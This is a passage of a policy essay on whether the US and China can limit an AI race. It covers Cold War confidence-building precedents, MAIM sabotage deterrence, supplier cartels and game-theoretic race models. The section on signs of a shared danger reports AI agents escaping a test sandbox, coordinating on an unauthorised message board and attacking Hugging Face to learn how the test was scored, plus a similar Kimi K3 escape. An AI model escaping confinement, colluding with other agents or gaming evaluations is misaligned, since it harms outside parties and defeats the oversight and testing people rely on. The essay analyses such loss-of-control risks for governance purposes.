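MIRI wants incident channels and notices of training runs as preparation for a ban. A more cautious group thinks such steps may be all Washington and Beijing can manage for years, but are still worth taking. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because, he said, the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data they would need to negotiate. He would begin with standards, principles and guidelines.

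Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* traces this view to an advisory committee that Robert Oppenheimer chaired in the early 1950s. The committee told the State Department that the Soviet bomb had made reliable international control impossible, but that unlimited competition would be suicidal. It recommended partial limits, with enough verification to catch major violations and no more openness than Moscow could tolerate.

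### Hotlines, rules at sea and shared tests

A confidence-building measure makes a state's conduct easier for its rivals to predict or understand, usually without reducing its forces. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). It created the "hotline", a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Each government maintained its own end. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted to keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

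The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships were colliding, and their aircraft were making threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required each navy to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other's formations and keep its surveillance ships at a safe distance. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

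The number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Better relations in the early 1970s probably helped, but the decade also included the much worse years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The navies met every year to discuss complaints, and their first review produced a protocol covering merchant ships. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes how the Pentagon once withheld approval for a review. A legal adviser pointed out that the Soviets could then accuse the Americans of breaking the accord, and that the review was the proper place to raise violations. The delegation was in Moscow two weeks later. In 1980 the Americans refused the lavish social events but still held the meeting. American and Russian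 officers were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

Neither agreement needed inspectors, because a caller knows at once if nobody answers the hotline, and a captain whose ship is nearly rammed already has the evidence. Neither side gave up ships or missiles, so neither had much to gain by cheating. A cap on AI training is much harder to police because a breach happens inside the rival's building and leaves the rival with a better model. Both Cold War agreements were binding, but they took effect as executive agreements, without a Senate vote.

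Proposals for AI borrow from these cases. An article in Lawfare suggests an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" based on a 1971 US-Soviet accord about nuclear accidents, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. The AI version could require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with a more modest step, "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Sheehan wants technical exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Better tests would help each country evaluate its own models even if the other did not use them.

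A third kind of measure is a rule for a single military use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends that the two countries hold a dialogue on military AI, building on their November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. No outsider can inspect launch software, so such a rule relies on self-interest, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

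Drones offer an easier case. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft. Doing this to a crewed aircraft would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The article recommends that the United States and China extend their existing agreements to uncrewed systems and agree on a way to signal that operators have lost control of one.

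None of these measures limits anyone's AI, which is their main weakness. Two states could report every incident promptly and still race each other. The measures also depend on both sides using them in a crisis, and China has often declined to. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan air collision of 2001. A military telephone link went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. The two countries also set up a consultation mechanism on maritime safety in 1998, but it proved inadequate in a naval dispute in 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009).

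The US-Soviet naval talks may have lasted because officers with a practical problem to solve ran them. If so, an AI channel between engineers would probably last longer than one between foreign ministries. But Chan thinks nothing will happen on the Chinese side without approval from the top leadership, which could later withdraw it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that could begin without any agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that might dominate it or escape everyone's control, and that fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

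The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism is different. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of the nuclear case. Let *V* be what a state gains from a successful first strike, *π* the chance of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

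If *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed 112 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 9,010 when it has a 10% chance. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make attacking almost pointless. Under the model's assumptions, the loser of a race for superintelligence has no second strike because the winner dominates it completely, so MAIM has to work before anyone wins.

States would escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to Jason Ross Arnold's critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), maintaining this arrangement requires rivals to communicate, watch each other, develop ways to sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would spare civilians.

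For any of this to deter a rival, a state must be able to see the rival's project. Large data centres are easy to find, but Arnold objects that better algorithms are not. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A government with poor information might attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss the dangerous one. The spying needed to avoid these mistakes could also help that government steal the technology.

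Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that threats of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) had already called this circular, because a state must be able to see an activity before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but is supposed to use that threat to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add inspections later. That answers the objection only while AI companies remain as easy to spy on as they were in 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most of them "remarkably lax".

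The rival must also know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold called an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a state that waited for full automation would be reacting at the last possible moment.

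Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison doesn't help much, because everyone would notice a blackout, while automation is gradual. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that coding agents' role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the same process.

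Last, the threat has to be credible. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over apparently harmless research, though they think one might if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

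Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. In war games that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams often slow each other's projects through sabotage without stopping them.

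A calculation with invented numbers shows why delay matters so much. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 10. Let *q* be the chance that the rival notices the project, decides to act and succeeds. Let *f* be the share of the prize that a sabotaged project still delivers in the end, and *H* any further punishment. A government that simply weighs expected gains will stay out of the race only if

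*q* > 9 / (10(1 − *f*) + *H*).

| What sabotage does | *f* | *H* | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends the project | 0 | 0 | Above 90% |
| Delays it, at a loss of half its value | 0.5 | 0 | Impossible (above 180%) |
| Ends it, and the attacker inflicts further harm worth 10 | 0 | 10 | Above 45% |
| Delays it, with the same further harm | 0.5 | 10 | Above 60% |

A rival with a 90% chance each of noticing a project, acting against it and succeeding would stop only 73% of projects, too few to deter a government even if the sabotage were permanent. Adding punishment makes deterrence much easier, but it means attacking things other than the AI project, which MIRI warns carries a far higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. A government that was cautious or feared losing control of its own AI would need less deterring than the formula implies, so MAIM works best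 on governments that already partly want to stop. For example, if fear of losing control cut the value of the prize from 10 to 2, a 50% chance of permanent sabotage would be enough to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the point about delay. They say MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined rival, makes that rival spend money on protection and steers it towards safer methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow progress but not stop it permanently.

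Hendrycks and Khoja also compared their scheme to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, but the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to locate its enriched uranium. And Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

Mazarr proposes roughly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. This conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers secured their projects against hacking, a state that still wanted to stop one would have only missiles left. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many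 small advances, so no single moment will justify an attack. If he is wrong, the pressure to break the promise would be greatest when keeping it mattered most.

### Agreements among a few suppliers

Some technologies depend on so few suppliers that an agreement among them can affect everyone else. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven governments began meeting in London to coordinate their nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of these meetings, now has 48 members, including China since 2004. It has no treaty, but its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and conditions of sale, and each enforces them through its own export laws. The Australia Group has done much the same for chemical and biological materials since 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force.

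Groups like these need little international inspection because each government polices its own exporters. They can also start before every state agrees, and outsiders may join later to gain access or respectability. Missile-launch notification spread similarly. According to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), it began as a US-Soviet agreement in 1988 and is now part of the Hague Code of Conduct, to which 145 states subscribe. China does not subscribe, but it has a separate notification agreement with Russia.

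Advanced chips are the obvious good to control for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep these chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, as well as to threaten sabotage, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would give chip suppliers a way to enforce safety rules. Part of a suppliers' group already exists. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, joined the United States in restricting sales to China. MIRI suggests that deterrence would work better if states drew their red lines at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch than research.

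This approach is weakest at securing commitments from China and the United States, the countries a treaty most needs to bind. The Soviet Union was in the London talks from the start, whereas the chip coalition excludes China and aims to hold it back. Like Belfield's agreement, the coalition also puts little pressure on the United States, which leads it.

An agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from terrorists would be a closer parallel with London. Both countries would be suppliers, since Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download. Mazarr suggests coordination against AI-assisted biological weapons. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls for a conditional safety treaty between the two powers, with chip controls on equal terms, and predicts that the rest of the world would follow. Starting with those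 two countries would involve the right parties, but they would still have to overcome the rivalry that makes a wider treaty difficult.

### Whether small steps lead to a treaty

People who favour small steps can cite the Cold War. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Less than seven weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Small measures also create habits and contacts, and CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, notes that states can turn norms of behaviour into law. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe the tools of deterrence as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements.

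The sequence is weak evidence that small agreements lead to large ones. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the hotline probably did little to bring it about. The Incidents at Sea Agreement came out of the same Moscow summit in May 1972 as the first limits on strategic missiles. In both cases, small and large agreements probably came at about the same time mainly because the two governments had become willing to deal with each other. The timing is still evidence against the fear that small steps get in the way of large ones.

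The best historical support for that fear comes from the 1990s. Gallagher writes that many former champions of binding arms control decided that voluntary transparency and practical projects would reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties, which required long negotiations and bitter ratification fights. The George W. Bush administration then considered formal arms control dangerous if it restricted American weapons. When Barack Obama returned to treaties, even the New START agreement of 2010 was harder to ratify than his supporters had hoped. On this reading, voluntary measures replaced treaties, and the political support and expertise that treaties need declined. The same could happen with AI if a working dialogue lets leaders feel they have dealt with the problem.

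But Gallagher puts more of the blame on opponents who set out to weaken arms control, and she shows that ambitious agreements carry risks too. The missile treaties of the 1970s provoked a backlash from Americans who believed that Moscow was using them to gain superiority, rather than building momentum for deeper cuts. The 1980 election then brought officials who shared that belief to power. A premature AI treaty could provoke a similar backlash.

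A stronger objection to small steps is that they are slow. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on strategic missiles. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year for nine years, it would increase about 46,000-fold. It probably won't grow that fast for that long, but negotiators who waited nine years would face a very different technology.

How far small steps help bring about a limit on AI therefore depends on which ones governments choose. If governments gave notice of large training runs, negotiators would learn how many there are and how big, which they would need to know to set a cap. Shared tests could help them agree on which abilities are dangerous, and records of chip sales would start a register. A hotline might prevent a war, but it would not bring a limit on AI any closer unless governments also used it to exchange such information.

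## Is the rivalry really zero-sum?

The AI race stops being zero-sum once an uncontrolled system could ruin both the United States and China, because some outcomes are then worse for both. That alone doesn't make a treaty likely. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both states race even though they would be better off if both held back. A shared danger can change their choices, but only if it is large enough and both governments believe in it.

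### Adding a shared catastrophe to the payoffs

In the earlier illustration, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Now suppose that racing may also cause a catastrophe that costs each state *L*. The chance of this is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do. Two hurried projects have more chances to go wrong than one, so *p* is larger than *q*. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, become:

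| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1 − *qL*, 4 − *qL* |
| **United States races** | 4 − *qL*, 1 − *qL* | 2 − *pL*, 2 − *pL* |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 − *qL* by racing, so holding back is better once *qL* > 1. If China races, the United States gets 2 − *pL* by racing and 1 − *qL* by holding back, so racing is still better while (*p* − *q*)*L* < 1. Only the extra danger from a second racer affects this second choice, because American restraint does not reduce the danger China already creates.

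Take *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.15:

| Shared loss *L* | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best policy for each state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Do the same as the rival |
| 25 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.75 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With a loss of 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people assume this kind of game when they say America must build advanced AI because China otherwise will. With a loss of 15, the game becomes Jervis's stag hunt, in which neither state gains by being the only one to abandon joint restraint or joint racing, and which of the two they settle into depends on trust. The United States should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that China will. With a loss of 12, it would need to see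 at least a two-in-three chance. With a loss above 20, each state would stop racing even if the other continued.

These numbers represent what leaders believe, and the two governments may believe different things. If Washington expects a loss of 5 and Beijing expects a loss of 15, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing's best response is then to race too, so the less worried government determines what both do.

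Concern for relative gains weakens the effect of a shared danger. If each state subtracts *r* times its rival's payoff from its own, as in the earlier example, racing alone stops paying only when

*qL* > (1 + 2*r*) / (1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5, the loss *L* has to exceed 40 rather than 10. At *r* = 1, where the contest is zero-sum, the loss cancels out and no catastrophe is big enough. A state with *r* = 1 would be indifferent to its own destruction if its rival were destroyed too. Realists don't think states are like that, because they hold that states care about relative gains in order to survive. So the literal zero-sum claim is false for any government that wants its country to survive. The serious version of the claim is that *r* is high and *L* is small or unlikely.

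### Models of careless racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race between several teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

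With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous as enmity between teams grows and, in most cases, as more teams join. Surprisingly, it is safest when teams don't know where anyone stands. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team without any such information behaves as if it had an average position to protect. This is awkward for treaty advocates, because inspections would show each country how close the other was.

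But this result depends on the model's assumptions that teams choose their safety level once and cannot agree to slow down. Under those assumptions, information about rivals can alarm teams but cannot help them cooperate. The model is therefore more useful for showing the danger of a race with good spying and no treaty than for arguing against inspections.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states, a leader and a laggard, that choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Both suffer if it fails. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win. Safety research can also backfire, because a state may deploy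 a more powerful form of the technology once it becomes safer.

When China trails in a technology, the model implies that a modest American lead may be the most dangerous. American policy aims for a lead large enough to discourage China, but it could produce one just small enough to make China reckless. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact for this situation. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides comply out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. If the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only when the gap between the two falls within a certain range.

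### Models in which restraint can pay

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions that supporters of a race make: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care most about survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. AI powerful enough to defeat a great power's army could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

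The risk of attack is one reason for *p* to be larger than *q*, since when two states are nearly level in the race, each has a motive to attack before the other pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The printed table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to the one that defects against it, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival did. Their argument works only if those two figures are swapped, in which case a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. This is why they say verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But the 10 is an illustrative figure rather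 than an estimate, and the required confidence rises quickly if the reward for mutual cooperation is smaller.

They also concede that a rational state may still race if it thinks a rival's success likelier than losing control of its own system.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries without fixing the size of the danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one country will develop AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*.

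A country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating. If this gain exceeds the shared loss *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they face a coordination game in which joint caution is stable. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, which makes the gain 2. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, but can cooperate if *c* is 3. To choose caution, each country's confidence that the other will be cautious must be at least the gain divided by *c*, which is 67% when *c* is 3 and 20% when *c* is 10.

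In this model the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both, so *p* equals *q* and neither country would ever slow down alone. When the countries chose repeatedly, cooperation could survive even a large prize, provided AGI seemed distant and careful development brought greater benefits in the meantime. That hope is weaker now than in 2025 because AI has advanced so quickly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of such games at RAND, the research institute that also published the 2025 model. It too finds that adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

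Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a capability gap and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. They express the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, their formulas give these results:

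| Outcome | Two equal states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Trust decides | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A clear leader makes a mutual pause easier once racing could do great harm, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader has little need to hurry. When the potential harm is lower, the laggard is the problem, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

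Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium, but in their equations a state that "pauses" still develops AI, with complete safety but somewhat more slowly, and can still win. The results therefore support mutual caution better than a ban, under which neither state would win. They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but most of the official actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the present American administration took office. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

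The newest of these models lets each side watch the other and respond. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing development enough for safety research to catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether selfish firms would slow down without government intervention, and think their answer might also apply to the United States and China.

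In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main type they study, and if it is high, pacing prevails. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

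Suppose joint racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing would then give up five percentage points of growth a year, so the firms would do better by pacing together if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. For pacing to hold, each firm would also have to resist the temptation to pull ahead, which is a harder condition to meet.

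Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can keep a new system private for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, since the two models describe different situations. Knowing a rival's position is harmful when a team can only use it to cut corners, but useful when each side can reward the other's restraint and respond to a breach.

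### When someone is going to race anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. A state deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI compares leading with following. If the system is unsafe, leader and follower suffer the same ruin, so it cancels out of the comparison, even for a state that cares only about its own payoff.

Let *π* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* the prize, *D* the shared damage and *I* the cost of deployment, and suppose the follower gets none of the prize. Leading beats following when

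*V* > *I* / *π*,

but deployment is worth its risks only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *π* is 0.9, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 1, a state will deploy for any prize above 1.1, but the gamble has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 112, the same threshold the nuclear attacker faced in the earlier example. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the damage grows.

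This gets worse when a state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 90% and its rival's at 80%, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 100. It would then deploy even a worthless AI to keep the rival from going first. Tan therefore expects that smaller accidents won't serve as warnings, because they leave the winner's advantage intact.

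He contrasts his model, which assumes that the rival is already accelerating, with that of Abraham and colleagues, which describes the choice before a race begins. In the table with *L*, his case is the column in which China races and American racing adds no further danger. His deployment formula includes no option in which both states wait. It explains why neither would stop alone, but it is little help in predicting what they would do if each could see the other stopping.

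Tan also finds that sharing the prize would remove the suicide region. With the numbers above, the follower would need almost half the prize. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance would find it very hard to promise that much, and its rival would struggle to believe the promise.

Together, the models give little support to the claim that great powers must race. In the models, whether a state races depends heavily on how much it would gain by winning, and on whether it thinks its restraint would reduce the danger or just let another state create it.

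### What American chip controls suggest

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for these chips because the US government thinks those countries pose a higher than normal risk of passing them on to China, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

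The rule also requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before renting out large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Chinese companies had been training models in foreign data centres, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will hurt them.

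A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the US chip rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). After the summit, analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the chip curbs were among the issues that could test a fragile détente.

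This is good evidence that Washington will give up sales and accept diplomatic friction to slow China. Together with the official talk of winning and dominance quoted earlier, it suggests that American leaders care a lot about being first. But it is not evidence that they think the contest is zero-sum. The Korea Times reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. A government that minded every Chinese gain as much as an American loss would have had little reason to exempt them.

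The controls are also consistent with a belief in shared danger, if American officials trust their own companies to be careful and doubt that Chinese ones will be. This applies the reasoning of Tan's confident engineer to foreign policy. An official who feared losing control of any advanced AI, American or Chinese, would want to slow both countries, but the controls slow only one.

The administration is also divided over how to regulate foreign sales of advanced chips, especially Nvidia's, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. A payoff table treats a government as a single decision-maker, and Beijing could see a change of personnel as a change in US beliefs.

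### Signs of a shared danger

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that incidents like this have intensified debate about immediate hazards and existential risk. Her column also discusses an escape from a closed test environment involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

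The incidents are most relevant to *q*. One developer's failure damaged an organisation that had no part in the test, which is how a shared loss would begin. They are much weaker evidence about *L*, since breaking into a company is far less serious than ruining two great powers. Governments can also draw opposite lessons from them. Chinese officials could see a reason for joint limits, or proof that American laboratories are careless and that China needs its own systems.

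Some official Chinese writing now takes the danger seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled, in translation, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

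The essay appeared amid existing concern in China about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. Global Times, a party newspaper, relayed those warnings in an article that David Cowhig's translation blog (2026) translated into English. According to Thorbecke, a Chinese government safety framework also warns of a possible self-accelerating trend in AI.

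But Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. Both reactions could be sincere, since Chinese leaders might think AI is dangerous and also think that a slowdown led by American companies would serve American interests. A party journal guides officials on what they may worry about, but that is a weaker step than ordering a company to stop training a model. The essay is the best evidence so far that Beijing's estimate of *L* is rising, but it doesn't show how high the estimate is.

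American concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Yet two months later, American chip policy was still based on staying ahead.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Supporters of an AI race often assume that China is in the same race. Their favourite evidence is Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in September 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this as proof that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

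Others think Chinese leaders mainly want to spread AI through factories, offices and public services, which is the purpose of the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. In the newsletter piece *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) finds that Chinese developers are not writing the kind of essays about superintelligence and its dangers that American developers publish, and says that China takes note of the warnings and "pragmatically ships". The lack of such essays is thin evidence, because a company can pursue superintelligence without publishing essays about it.

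The two readings are compatible up to a point. Alibaba is a company, so its roadmap does not show what the state wants, any more than OpenAI's ambitions show what American policy is. Chips used for factories can also train a larger model. A government short of the best chips might emphasise adoption because it has little choice, then change its strategy if it got more of them.

In the model from Abraham and colleagues, the gap between coming first and coming second is small for a country that cares mostly about adoption, since it can adopt what others invent. If *A* − *B* is 2 instead of 8, accelerating gains only 0.5, and even a modest shared loss is enough to make joint caution stable. If China is such a country, it would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence that left ordinary models alone. It would object far more to a general cap on computing power, because adoption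 needs computing power too.

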